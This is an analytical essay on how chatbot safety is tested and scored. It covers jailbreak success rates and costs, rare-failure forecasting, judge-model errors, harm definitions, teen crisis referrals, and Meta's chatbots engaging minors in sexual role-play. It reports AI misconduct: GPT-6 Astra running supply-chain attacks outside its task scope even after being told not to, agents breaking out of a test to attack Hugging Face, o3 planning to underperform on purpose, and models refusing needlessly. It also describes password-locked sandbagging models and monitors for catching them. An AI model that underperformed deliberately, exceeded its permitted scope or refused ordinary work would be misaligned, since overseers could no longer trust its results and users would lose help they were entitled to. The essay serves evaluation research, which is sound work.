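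Suppose a chatbot has a probability *p* of giving a dangerous reply each time someone sends it a certain prompt. The chance of a safe reply is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *k* independent attempts all produce safe replies is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one dangerous reply is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If a prompt has a 0.2% chance of producing a dangerous reply on each attempt, the chance of getting at least one is about 18% in 100 attempts and about 63% in 500. A developer who sends the prompt once will probably report that the model is safe, while a critic who sends it 500 times will probably report that it isn't.

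The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of producing a failure and that one attempt doesn't affect the next. Suppose instead that one prompt in 500 always produces a dangerous reply and the others never do. The average failure rate is still 0.2%, and a tester who tries 500 prompts chosen at random still has about a 63% chance of finding a failure. But a tester who picks one prompt at random and sends it 500 times has only a 0.2% chance. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test of GPT-4o, failures also depended largely on the prompt. With an average failure rate of 53%, the formula predicts that practically every prompt would fail at least once in 20 attempts, yet 24 of the 60 prompts never did.

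*Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), Help Net Security's summary of the International AI Safety Report, puts the success rate of prompt injection at about 50% when attackers get ten attempts. Prompt injection usually means hiding instructions in text that the model will read. If the attempts were independent, each would need only a 6.7% chance of success to produce that result, and a tester who tried each attack once would report 6.7%. People who learn from each refusal can do better than this calculation predicts, while those who lose their accounts after a few attempts will do worse.

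### Forecasting rare failures

Developers test models on thousands of prompts before releasing them to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict from a small test how a model would behave on a much larger set of prompts. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, a developer that could use such forecasts.

One method gives each prompt its own probability of producing a harmful reply. If users send *n* prompts and get one reply to each, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). This chance can be high even if no single prompt is likely to produce a harmful reply.

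Jones and colleagues estimated these probabilities even for prompts that the model nearly always refused. They plotted the ten highest probabilities on a logarithmic scale, where the highest values tend to fall along a straight line. They then extended the line to estimate the highest probability in a larger set of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, their estimates for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. That is impressive for such a small sample, but when the forecast is 1%, the true probability could still be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

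Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. When Jones and colleagues collected full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku in a smaller test, the forecasts remained fairly accurate. But the small and large sets of prompts always came from the same source, so the method can't predict what will happen when attackers change tactics in response to refusals, or when people start using a chatbot for something new.

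### The price of a jailbreak

AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts need to find a "universal jailbreak", a method that works on a wide range of harmful requests. For biological misuse, they needed 10 minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later, a roughly 40-fold increase. AISI still found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. These results support both developers who say their safeguards have improved a great deal and critics who say all of them have failed.

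The improvement is also uneven. Xander Davies of AISI said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harms (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*). He thought this could explain why people quickly post toxic replies online from a model that looked robust in its system card. The developer has put most of its effort into preventing the most serious harm, while the public is testing for all the others.

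FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, measures how much it costs to find a universal jailbreak. It defines this as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or cybersecurity. In July 2026 it ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four models, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost for those two above $14,200.

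Expertise made attacks on Grok 4.5 much more successful. The 1,000 random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks, a success rate of about 6%, while the 500 expert-guided attacks produced 385, or 77%. The number of attempts is therefore a poor measure of effort unless the tester also says who designed them.

The two models with no failures did much better than the others, but they may still be breakable. If one attack in 500 worked, 1,500 independent attacks would still all fail about 5% of the time. FAR.AI also used only publicly documented techniques, whereas AISI's experts had to invent a new one for the model that took them seven hours.

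How hard a tester should try depends on whom the safeguard is meant to stop. A teenager in distress might rephrase a request a few times, but someone planning a biological attack might keep trying for weeks. Seven hours of expert work is far more than most users would attempt, but once an expert publishes a jailbreak, other people can copy it. AISI needed only 10 minutes for the earlier model because the weakness was already public.

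### Models that hide an ability

Testers can also miss an ability because the model doesn't use it during the test. When a model does this deliberately, researchers call it "sandbagging". In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models with abilities they had hidden on purpose, to find out whether testers could detect sandbagging.

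Researchers trained each model to copy a weaker model's answers unless the prompt began and ended with a password, in which case it copied a stronger model's answers. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" During training they also used wrong passwords, such as "I bought a dog from the pet store", so that other odd sentences wouldn't trigger the stronger answers. A tester who didn't know the password would see only the weaker performance.

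Testers have since recovered such abilities fairly easily, by changing the prompts and by training the model further, according to *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). Further training also worked in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), an exercise in which one team of testers examined ten models. But its researchers warned that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms because of goals it has developed or its own reasoning about the situation. They also tried several ways of looking inside the models, and some seemed promising, but only after the exercise had ended and they knew which models were sandbagging. With so few models and only one team, they couldn't estimate how often any method would succeed.

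The 2026 researchers trained their own models to resist both prompting and further training. They argue that if a hidden ability is easy to recover, a tester's success may only show that the researchers hid it badly. Researchers must also check that the ability still exists, because training can destroy it by accident.

To detect sandbagging, AISI compared an automated monitor that read the model's replies and written reasoning with a classifier that examined the network's internal activity. On small models, the classifier worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while the monitor got worse as tasks became harder. Both were less accurate on a larger model that was using tools. Detection is difficult partly because honest mistakes look much like deliberate ones, and models make more mistakes on hard tasks.

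Retraining the model has given the best results so far, but few developers let outside testers do this with a closed model. A developer that reports finding no dangerous ability should at least say whether it tried retraining.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Both companies had expert staff and plenty of computing power, but neither knew the other's models well. Each gave the other access through its API and relaxed some of its filters for the tests.

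Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. In the largest part of its work, a version of Claude played the user in long simulated conversations, and another Claude model scored the results. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported that o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models on most tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, including requests about drugs, bombs and terrorist attacks.

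Anthropic also used a second automated tester, which looked for weaknesses without a list of scenarios. It made many short attempts and changed its approach when one failed. On this test, o3 did no better than Claude. Its persistence may have exposed weaknesses that the prepared scenarios missed, though the two testers also used different versions of Claude and different scoring.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models followed the developer's instructions very well when a user tried to override them, but were somewhat worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models answered more questions correctly but also made up more answers.

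Each company found the other's models too cautious in some way. In Anthropic's tests, o3 refused needlessly most often, in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because Anthropic tested extreme situations while OpenAI asked factual questions.

Both companies warned against treating their results as a precise comparison. Anthropic designed its tools for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with them in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic's set-up also discarded the models' private reasoning between turns. In one test, the models had to complete a harmful task without a monitor noticing. Claude succeeded more often, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the gap to the set-up. OpenAI's models may have looked safer because Anthropic's tools made them less competent.

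OpenAI had the opposite problem. Its red-teamers had found some of the test prompts by attacking its own models, and it had developed most of its scenarios for scheming (deceiving people in pursuit of a goal) against its smaller models. Claude might have had weaknesses that nobody at OpenAI had thought to look for. Developers are right that testing a model well takes experience with it. But OpenAI also said that Anthropic's more unusual scenarios were valuable because they went beyond OpenAI's usual tests, which is a good reason to let outsiders test models too.

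### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI's report on the exchange describes a scenario that gave o3 reason to expect that a high score would lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge. o3's written reasoning included a plan to answer some questions wrongly on purpose and score no more than 50%. OpenAI had designed the scenario to provoke this kind of behaviour, so it doesn't show that o3 would do the same in an ordinary test.

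AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for signs of spontaneous sandbagging. It found no case in which a model's written reasoning showed that it intended to underperform. But in a few cases, models recognised that they were in a test and behaved differently. AISI acknowledged that models could be sandbagging in ways its monitor can't detect.

In September 2026, AISI published tests of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated software project. The model completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting harmful code in software that other people will use, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. The targets were outside the scope of the task, and GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked them after AISI clarified the limits in its instructions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports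 that AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks.

AISI thought the main limitation was that GPT-6 Astra might have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. A model that thinks the targets are imaginary might attack more readily than it would in real life, while one that expects to be watched might hold back. AISI thought it possible that GPT-6 Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation, partly because of earlier incidents, such as one in July when OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and attacked a real company, Hugging Face.

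If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, repeating the test won't fix the problem, because the results will all be misleading.

### When testers overstate their success

Testers who try hard to find failures can also count failures that aren't real. A model that doesn't refuse may still give a vague or useless answer. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) noted in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that most papers on jailbreaks claimed their methods were highly effective, often with success rates near 100%. They found that existing scoring methods significantly overstated how well the jailbreaks worked, compared with human judgments.

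Souly and colleagues created StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden questions with a stricter scoring method. A judge model decides whether the reply refuses the request, then rates from 1 to 5 how convincing and how specific it is. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, one attack fell from first place to last under a rule of this kind. Even this method may be too generous. The instructions that Nguyen and colleagues reproduce tell the judge to "err on the side of giving higher scores". The judge is also asked to comment on any errors in the reply but doesn't score correctness, so a confident, detailed reply that is completely wrong might still score highly.

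OpenAI tested Claude with an updated version of StrongREJECT, using 60 questions and about 20 variations of each. The main score covered only the most harmful 10% of replies, so a few successful attacks could lower it considerably. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read many of the supposed failures and concluded that mistakes by the model that graded the replies explained most of the gap.

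One prompt came from an imaginary landlord who wanted to turn away families and disabled people without appearing to discriminate. Sonnet 4 refused and listed lawful ways to choose tenants, which the judge counted as a success. Opus 4 gave similar lawful advice and explained the landlord's duties under the Fair Housing Act but didn't explicitly refuse, and the judge counted its reply as a failure.

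The formula for repeated attempts applies to these mistakes too. If a judge wrongly marks 0.2% of safe replies as harmful, a tester who collects 500 safe replies has about a 63% chance of reporting at least one failure that never happened. The more attempts a tester makes, the more important it is for a person to read the replies the judge marked as harmful.

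## What counts as harm and who scores it

Two careful readers can disagree about whether a reply is harmful because they use different rules. Under the *risky-information rule*, a reply is harmful if it contains anything that could contribute to someone getting hurt. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) used a rule of this kind in *Fake Friend*. Under the *policy rule*, a reply is harmful if it breaks a written policy, usually the developer's own. Under the *user-outcome rule*, a reply is harmful if it would leave the user worse off. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) came close to this rule by asking whether the person could be in danger and what reasonable steps would help prevent the harm.

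Suppose a 15-year-old girl asks a chatbot how many calories she should eat to lose weight before summer. The chatbot tells her she is still growing, gives the usual daily range for active girls her age, recommends regular meals instead of a diet, and suggests talking to a doctor before she tries to lose weight.

A strict scorer using the risky-information rule could mark this reply as harmful, because the girl might treat the bottom of the range as a target. Most written policies would allow it, but the result depends on their wording. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested models against ten policies. One prohibits help with eating disorders, which this reply doesn't give. Another prohibits medical advice without a clear disclaimer that it isn't professional advice, and the reply might fail because it has none.

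Under the user-outcome rule, the answer depends on the girl. The advice would be sensible for most teenagers, but giving a number could be dangerous for someone like Vivian, one of the invented teenagers in Common Sense Media's test of parental alerts. Vivian is 17, has spent time in residential treatment for an eating disorder, and wants ChatGPT to support her calorie restriction "without reprimand". If the girl in the example doesn't mention such a history, neither the chatbot nor the scorer will have that information.

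The table compares this reply with two others the chatbot could have given.

| Reply | Risky-information rule | Policy rule | User-outcome rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with no explanation | Safe | Usually safe | Harmful if she then finds worse advice elsewhere |
| General advice with a calorie range | Harmful to a strict scorer | Usually safe | Helpful to most girls, risky for some |
| Strict diet far below her needs | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |

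The rules give the same result for the strict diet, but a tester who uses only the risky-information rule will prefer the refusal to the general advice. Some replies would probably pass all three rules. When a tester using a 13-year-old's account asked for a minimum number of calories, ChatGPT for Teens declined to give one. In the same conversation, it recognised signs of physical danger and repeatedly advised the user to tell her mother and see a paediatrician. Common Sense Media praised these answers.

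The policy rule can also be the strictest of the three. OpenAI's policy for under-18s prohibits first-person violent role-play, even if it isn't graphic. When a tester asked ChatGPT to play out a shooting at a carnival, it promised to keep the violence non-graphic, then narrated the scene as a father protecting his daughter. The scene included advice about finding cover and waiting for the emergency services, which would be hard to call dangerous information, but it still broke the policy.

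### OpenAI's move to safe completions

OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's models either to answer a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, explain why the company changed this approach. They asked o3 twice for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. o3 answered in full when the request looked like an engineering problem, but refused when the request began with "Tell me how to".

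For GPT-5, OpenAI trained the model to give as much help as its safety policy allows, an approach it calls *safe completion*. GPT-5 declined to give the technical details in the fireworks example, but suggested relevant safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets. During training, each reply gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

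*r* = *h* × *s*

A clearly dangerous reply has a safety score of zero, so it gets no reward however useful it is. A refusal with no explanation is safe but unhelpful, so it gets little reward. The model can get more reward by explaining why it won't answer and offering a safe alternative.

OpenAI also changed its policy on illegal activity. Under the old policy, the model had to refuse if a user was asking for advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the test is whether the reply would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". For example, ChatGPT can now describe common car-theft methods in general terms, but it can't give detailed instructions. If a user says he intends to hurt someone, it should refuse to give even general information.

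Yuan and colleagues compared the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. Judged by OpenAI's policies, GPT-5's reasoning version gave safe replies more often than o3 did, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 points on malicious ones. Because the two models differ in many ways besides safety training, the researchers also compared two smaller models that differed only in that training. There, safe completion made replies to ambiguous requests safer, while replies to other requests were about as safe as before.

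Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy also preferred the new approach. On requests related to illegal activity, they judged 90% of GPT-5's replies safe, compared with 85% of o3's. This makes it less likely that GPT-5 improved only by OpenAI's own definition. But the reviewers judged how much a reply risked enabling harm, not whether it contained any risky information.

When a developer switches to safe completions, its model's failure rate can rise sharply under the risky-information rule, which counts any relevant information as a failure. Suppose an old model gets 100 ambiguous requests, answers 30 in full and refuses the other 70. A new model gives a general answer to all 100. If the full answers break the developer's policy and the general ones don't, the failure rate falls from 30% to zero under the policy rule, but rises from 30% to 100% under the risky-information rule.

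CCDH blamed safe completion for GPT-5's worse results in its tests. Yuan and colleagues didn't test their models under the risky-information rule, so nobody can tell from their results whether CCDH was right.

OpenAI can reasonably object that CCDH's rule counts a vague answer and a detailed one as equally bad. On prompts related to biological weapons, a separate grader working without the policy rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. A count of harmful replies would not show this improvement.

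CCDH can respond that a partial answer may give a teenager enough to continue, and that she can ask for the missing details in her next message. Yuan and colleagues graded each reply separately, so their results don't show how often such a follow-up would work. The policy rule also gives the developer a lot of control over its own score. If OpenAI relaxed a policy, some replies that used to count as failures would count as safe, even though the replies themselves were the same.

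### Crisis referrals before and after ChatGPT for Teens

Researchers can avoid some of these arguments by counting how many replies refer the user to help. Common Sense Media sent ChatGPT the same 390 mental-health prompts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, using 13-year-olds' accounts that were linked to a parent's account. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource. Testers recorded whether each reply named a hotline, referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional, mentioned a general medical resource, or encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult. The table gives the results for the 201 prompts.

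| What the reply contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of those three | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" or "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

ChatGPT suggested hotlines less often and trusted adults more often, so whether it improved depends on which matters more. The share of responses offering any outside resource fell by three points, or about six prompts out of 201, which could easily be chance. The changes in hotlines and trusted adults are probably too large to be chance alone.

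Common Sense Media didn't count advice to talk to a trusted adult as a crisis resource. Counting it would have raised the share of cases in which ChatGPT for Teens provided a resource from 74% to at least 94%. Common Sense Media required 95% on each of the most serious subjects, and ChatGPT fell short on three: suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and eating disorders. Under the looser definition, ChatGPT might still have missed the threshold on some of them, but the result would have looked much less alarming.

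There are good arguments for both definitions. A parent or teacher can stay with a teenager, take her to hospital and remove anything dangerous, which a hotline can't do. But another of the invented teenagers, 14-year-old Amara, lives with an abusive father and says nobody is there for her. A hotline number would give her someone to call that night. The best reply would probably suggest both a trusted adult and a hotline. Common Sense Media wants ChatGPT to name a hotline whenever a prompt about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or psychosis warrants a referral.

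The results also varied more by subject than the overall figures show, so a developer and a critic could each find a subject that supported their case. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on drugs and alcohol. On suicide and self-harm, 88% of replies offered some resource in both periods. ChatGPT never named a hotline in response to the eating-disorder prompts, but the share of those replies with any resource rose from 78% to 83%.

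A chatbot can also refer users to crisis resources too often. The psychiatrists thought none of the 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT supplied one for 27 of them. A chatbot that ended every message with a hotline number would score 100% on the 201 serious prompts, but teenagers might soon stop reading the number. Testers who count missed referrals should also count unnecessary ones, as Common Sense Media did.

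Referral counts are also a poor measure of the rest of the reply. The clinical reviewers thought much of ChatGPT's advice after the launch was sound, and in some areas better than before. But before the launch, nearly every reply to the 201 prompts contained a question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger, and afterward only 13% did. One prompt came from a teenager whose friend had sent a picture of a cut and said goodbye. A reply could tell her to find an adult, and score well, without asking where the friend was.

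Common Sense Media acknowledges two limits of the before-and-after comparison. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and late September, so the teen mode might not have caused the differences. Common Sense Media also didn't calculate how often its raters agreed. This matters more for the psychiatrists' choice of the 201 prompts and the reviewers' opinions about quality than for hotlines, because people can easily agree on whether a reply includes a hotline. The safety rating doesn't depend on the comparison, because ChatGPT missed the 95% threshold in both periods.

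None of these measures shows whether a teenager would be safer after reading the reply. In its 2025 assessment, Common Sense Media didn't examine whether hotlines work or whether teenagers follow advice to seek help. Referrals are a reasonable substitute for evidence about outcomes, but they don't help users who ignore them.

OpenAI told Engadget that the testing didn't reflect "expert perspectives on how AI can support teens". It would help to know which experts the company meant and which measures they would use instead.

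### What "agency" means in Study mode

OpenAI and Common Sense Media also disagree about what counts as success when a teenager asks ChatGPT to do her homework. After the launch, a pop-up in Study mode, ChatGPT's tutoring setting, often gave students a choice of how to proceed, including "Show me the answer". It appeared in 43% of replies to a 13-year-old's account during Study Hours set by a parent, and in 90% of replies to a 17-year-old's account in Study mode.

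OpenAI told Common Sense Media that it wanted to introduce a little friction, give children agency and remind them of other ways to learn. Torney, of Common Sense Media, told Engadget that the two organisations have "fundamentally different definitions of what agency is". He compared ChatGPT to a private tutor who offers to do a pupil's homework, and said such a tutor would be fired.

With Study mode off, ChatGPT reminded students about Study mode in 91% of 80 runs and completed the assignment in all 80. Before the launch, it had completed about 80% of them, according to Common Sense Media. ChatGPT's success rate is therefore 91% if the aim is to make sure students know they have a choice, but zero if the aim is to stop it from doing their homework.

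OpenAI's position makes some sense for a 17-year-old who has finished a problem and wants to check the answer. It is weaker during Study Hours, because a parent has already decided the child should be studying. The user-outcome rule would require showing how the pop-up affects what students learn, and neither side has done so.

### When the scorer makes mistakes

Scorers would sometimes misapply a rule even if everyone agreed on it. When harmful replies are rare, false alarms can inflate the measured failure rate, just as they can inflate OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in distress.

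Suppose 2% of a chatbot's replies are harmful, and a scorer catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 replies, it flags 18 of the 20 harmful ones and 49 of the 980 safe ones. The reported failure rate is then 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and nearly three quarters of the flagged replies are safe.

If *t* is the true failure rate, *c* the share of harmful replies the scorer catches and *f* the share of safe replies it wrongly flags, then:

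reported rate = *c* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*)

These mistakes can also hide progress. If the developer halves the true rate to 1%, the reported rate falls only from 6.7% to about 5.9%. On a much more dangerous chatbot, the same scorer makes the opposite mistake. If half the replies are harmful, it reports 47.5%, because it misses more harmful replies than it wrongly flags safe ones. Testers who know the scorer's error rates can correct for them by rearranging the formula:

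*t* = (reported rate − *f*) ÷ (*c* − *f*)

Contreras tested 20 models in May and June 2025, using 25 prompts for each of ten written policies and collecting 5,000 replies. An AI scorer judged whether each reply broke the relevant policy, and refusals counted as safe. Average safety scores ranged from 86.2% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Command R, from the Canadian company Cohere. Scores varied even more by subject, from 95.7% on misinformation to 24.3% on privacy and impersonation.

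A person then checked 226 of the replies without seeing the scorer's verdicts. The scorer had flagged 91% of the unsafe replies, and 89% of the replies it flagged were unsafe. The sample contained 80 unsafe replies, so the scorer had wrongly flagged about 6% of the safe ones. If its error rates were the same for every model, Claude Haiku 3.5's true failure rate would be about 9% instead of the reported 14%. Command R's would be about 49% instead of 48%, so the gap between the two models would be larger than reported.

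The scorer's error rates must vary by subject. It flagged only 4.3% of all replies on misinformation, which would be very unlikely if it wrongly flagged 6% of the safe ones. To correct each score properly, Contreras would need people to check many more replies on every subject.

Contreras, who works for Aymara, the company that makes the scorer, also removed 24 of the 250 prompts because the scorer had applied the policy to them inconsistently. One, in a test about copyright, asked for the exact text of *War and Peace*, whose author died in 1910. Another came from someone who had found a lump and wanted a diagnosis. Removing prompts with no clear answer is sensible, but doing so before the human check probably made the scorer look more reliable than it would be on new prompts.

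Contreras's low scores on privacy and impersonation may partly reflect a disagreement about rules. He counts imitating a public figure without consent as a violation, but acknowledges that developers may see it as creative writing or satire. A developer could therefore score badly on his test while fully following its own policy.

### Disagreement among judge models

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judge models score the same replies, all written by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Of these replies, 300 covered subjects such as financial advice and hiring decisions, and another 56 concerned violence, self-harm and crime.

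Pairs of judges agreed about whether a reply was safe 92% of the time on violence and crime, and 74% of the time on advice and decisions. Two judges who each called 85% of replies safe at random would agree almost 75% of the time, so the researchers also used Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.60 for violence and crime. It was −0.04 for advice and decisions, where harm is less obvious, so the judges agreed no more than they would have by chance.

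Much of the disagreement came from one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which marked most of the advice as unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields. The other judges didn't apply that standard. A tester who replaced one of them with Haiku could turn a good safety score into a very poor one, even if the replies stayed the same.

Judges can also contradict themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked one reply safe in English but unsafe in Hindi translation because it lacked warnings, although the English version lacked them too. GPT-4o mini, judging its own advice, gave each reply the same safety verdict in all six languages, but this doesn't prove much because a judge that called everything safe would be just as consistent.

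Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human verdicts to compare the judges against, so they can't say which judge was right. The six judges were also mostly small or older models, and a newer one might do better. But their results give testers a reason to test a judge separately on each subject, because one that works well on violence may not work well on financial advice.

A developer that uses its own model as the judge may also undercount its chatbot's harmful replies. *RADAR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges are less likely to flag harmful replies from models in their own family. OpenAI used its own model as the judge in MentalHealthBench, and Anthropic did the same in its 2025 exchange with OpenAI. Neither choice proves that the scores were biased, but the developers could check at little expense by having another company's model score the same replies.

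Chen and colleagues suggest having several AI judges debate each reply. In their main example, a user asks how to make a "magic water" that lets people see their ancestors, and the chatbot mentions a traditional drink and recommends books on herbalism. A judge looking for explicit violations calls the reply safe, while one looking for hidden risks calls it unsafe. After a third judge criticises them both, they agree that it is unsafe. The judges reach agreement by adopting something close to the risky-information rule, and a developer could reasonably reject their verdict if the reply doesn't break its policy.

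### Disagreement among psychiatrists

Developers and critics both turn to clinicians to settle difficult cases, but clinicians disagree too, as they did when rating ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI in 2025. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied why in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with a shared scoring guide, then separately rated 360 chatbot replies about mental health, scoring each from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

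The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the replies. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor, and the psychiatrists' values ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. They disagreed most about replies involving hallucinations, suicide and self-harm, and least about ADHD.

In some respects, these figures make the disagreement sound worse than it was. The psychiatrists' scores typically differed from their shared average by about half a point on the five-point scale. If most of the replies were of similar quality, even small differences between raters would produce a low correlation. With only three psychiatrists, the study can't show how common each point of view is in the profession.

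In interviews, the three psychiatrists described different priorities, so carelessness alone doesn't explain why their scores differed. One first asked whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply might make a user close the chat and never try again. The third, who gave the lowest scores overall, wanted replies to take account of the user's culture and circumstances.

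The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether a chatbot had been clear about its limits. The strictest gave a high score only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The most lenient was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to offer therapy. Of the 170 replies that the lenient psychiatrist scored 4 out of 5, the strict one scored 163 a 2.

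Developers often average such scores, which in those cases would produce a 3 that neither psychiatrist thought was right. Jafari and colleagues recommend preserving the disagreement instead. If the passing mark were 3, the lenient psychiatrist would have passed all 360 replies on this measure, while the strict one would have failed at least 332. If a developer published both results, parents and regulators could decide which standard they wanted it to meet.

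## How far tests resemble real use

Even if a tester and a developer agreed on which replies were harmful, they could report very different failure rates for the same chatbot. A tester usually counts only conversations about dangerous subjects, while a developer can count every conversation its users have.

### The arithmetic of scale

Suppose a chatbot answers one billion messages a day. One message in 1,000 is hazardous, meaning that a bad answer could hurt someone, and the chatbot answers half of those badly. That makes 500,000 bad answers a day. A tester who sends only hazardous messages will correctly report a 50% failure rate, while a developer who counts all messages will correctly report that 99.95% of answers are safe.

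If *N* is the number of messages, *h* the share that are hazardous and *f* the failure rate on hazardous messages, then:

bad answers = *N* × *h* × *f*

An outside tester can estimate *f*, but only the developer has the logs to measure *N* and estimate *h*. A developer that publishes only the 99.95% combines *h* and *f*, so readers can't tell whether the chatbot handles hazardous messages well or just doesn't get many. The percentage can also rise without the chatbot getting any safer. If more coding and homework questions increase traffic to five billion messages a day, with the same million hazardous ones, the developer can report 99.99% while the chatbot still gives 500,000 bad answers a day.

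A perfect test result also leaves room for many failures. A tester who sees no failures in *n* independent tests can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failures is about 5%. After 1,000 clean tests on hazardous messages, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 bad answers a day if users sent a million hazardous messages daily. The calculation also assumes that the tester's messages are a random sample of the hazardous messages users send, which they almost never are.

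### Meta's 0.02%

Meta and the Wall Street Journal had a dispute of this kind in April 2025. The Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) describes hundreds of test conversations with the chatbots on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. Meta AI, the company's main assistant, took part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and many user-created chatbots would also do this with minors. Meta AI often refused at first or changed the subject, but the reporters could regularly get around this by asking it to return to the earlier scene.

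Meta called the testing manipulative. A spokesman said the use the reporters described was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", and that new measures would hinder others who wanted to "spend hours manipulating our products". But a Meta employee had written in an internal note that the AI would produce inappropriate content "within a few prompts", even for a user who said she was 13. People familiar with the work told the newspaper that Meta's AI characters were mainly used for companionship, often with romantic overtones. They were describing users of all ages, so this doesn't show how many teenagers used the characters that way.

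Meta also estimated that sexual content made up 0.02% of the responses that users under 18 received over 30 days through Meta AI and AI Studio, its tool for making custom chatbots, according to People of Color in Tech (2025). EMARKETER's *Meta's AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find* gives the same figure. The rate is low, but it contradicts the word "hypothetical" because it means that Meta's chatbots had sent sexual content to real minors.

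The denominator is every response to a minor, including help with homework, and the reports don't give the total. If each teenager received 500 responses in those 30 days, 0.02% would be one sexual response for every ten teenagers. One teenager in ten might have received one, or one in 1,000 might have received 100, which would be much more worrying. The percentage also doesn't show how the chatbots behaved when a conversation turned romantic. If only one response in 1,000 came in such a conversation, 0.02% would mean that a fifth of those responses were sexual.

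The 0.02% figure also depends on what Meta counted as sexual. Its internal standards once allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, though not to describe sexual actions in role-play, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. Meta said the document conflicted with its broader policies and that it had changed the standards. If Meta used the same distinction in its count, the 0.02% wouldn't have included a romantic conversation with a 13-year-old. Meta presumably also relied on users' registered ages, so a child who registered as an adult would have been counted as one.

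The tests couldn't show how often this happened, but they showed that Meta AI would engage in sexual role-play with a child's account. Meta then blocked such role-play for accounts registered to minors, which suggests it found the results useful. In tests after the change, Meta AI still often allowed it when a user merely said they were underage.

### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

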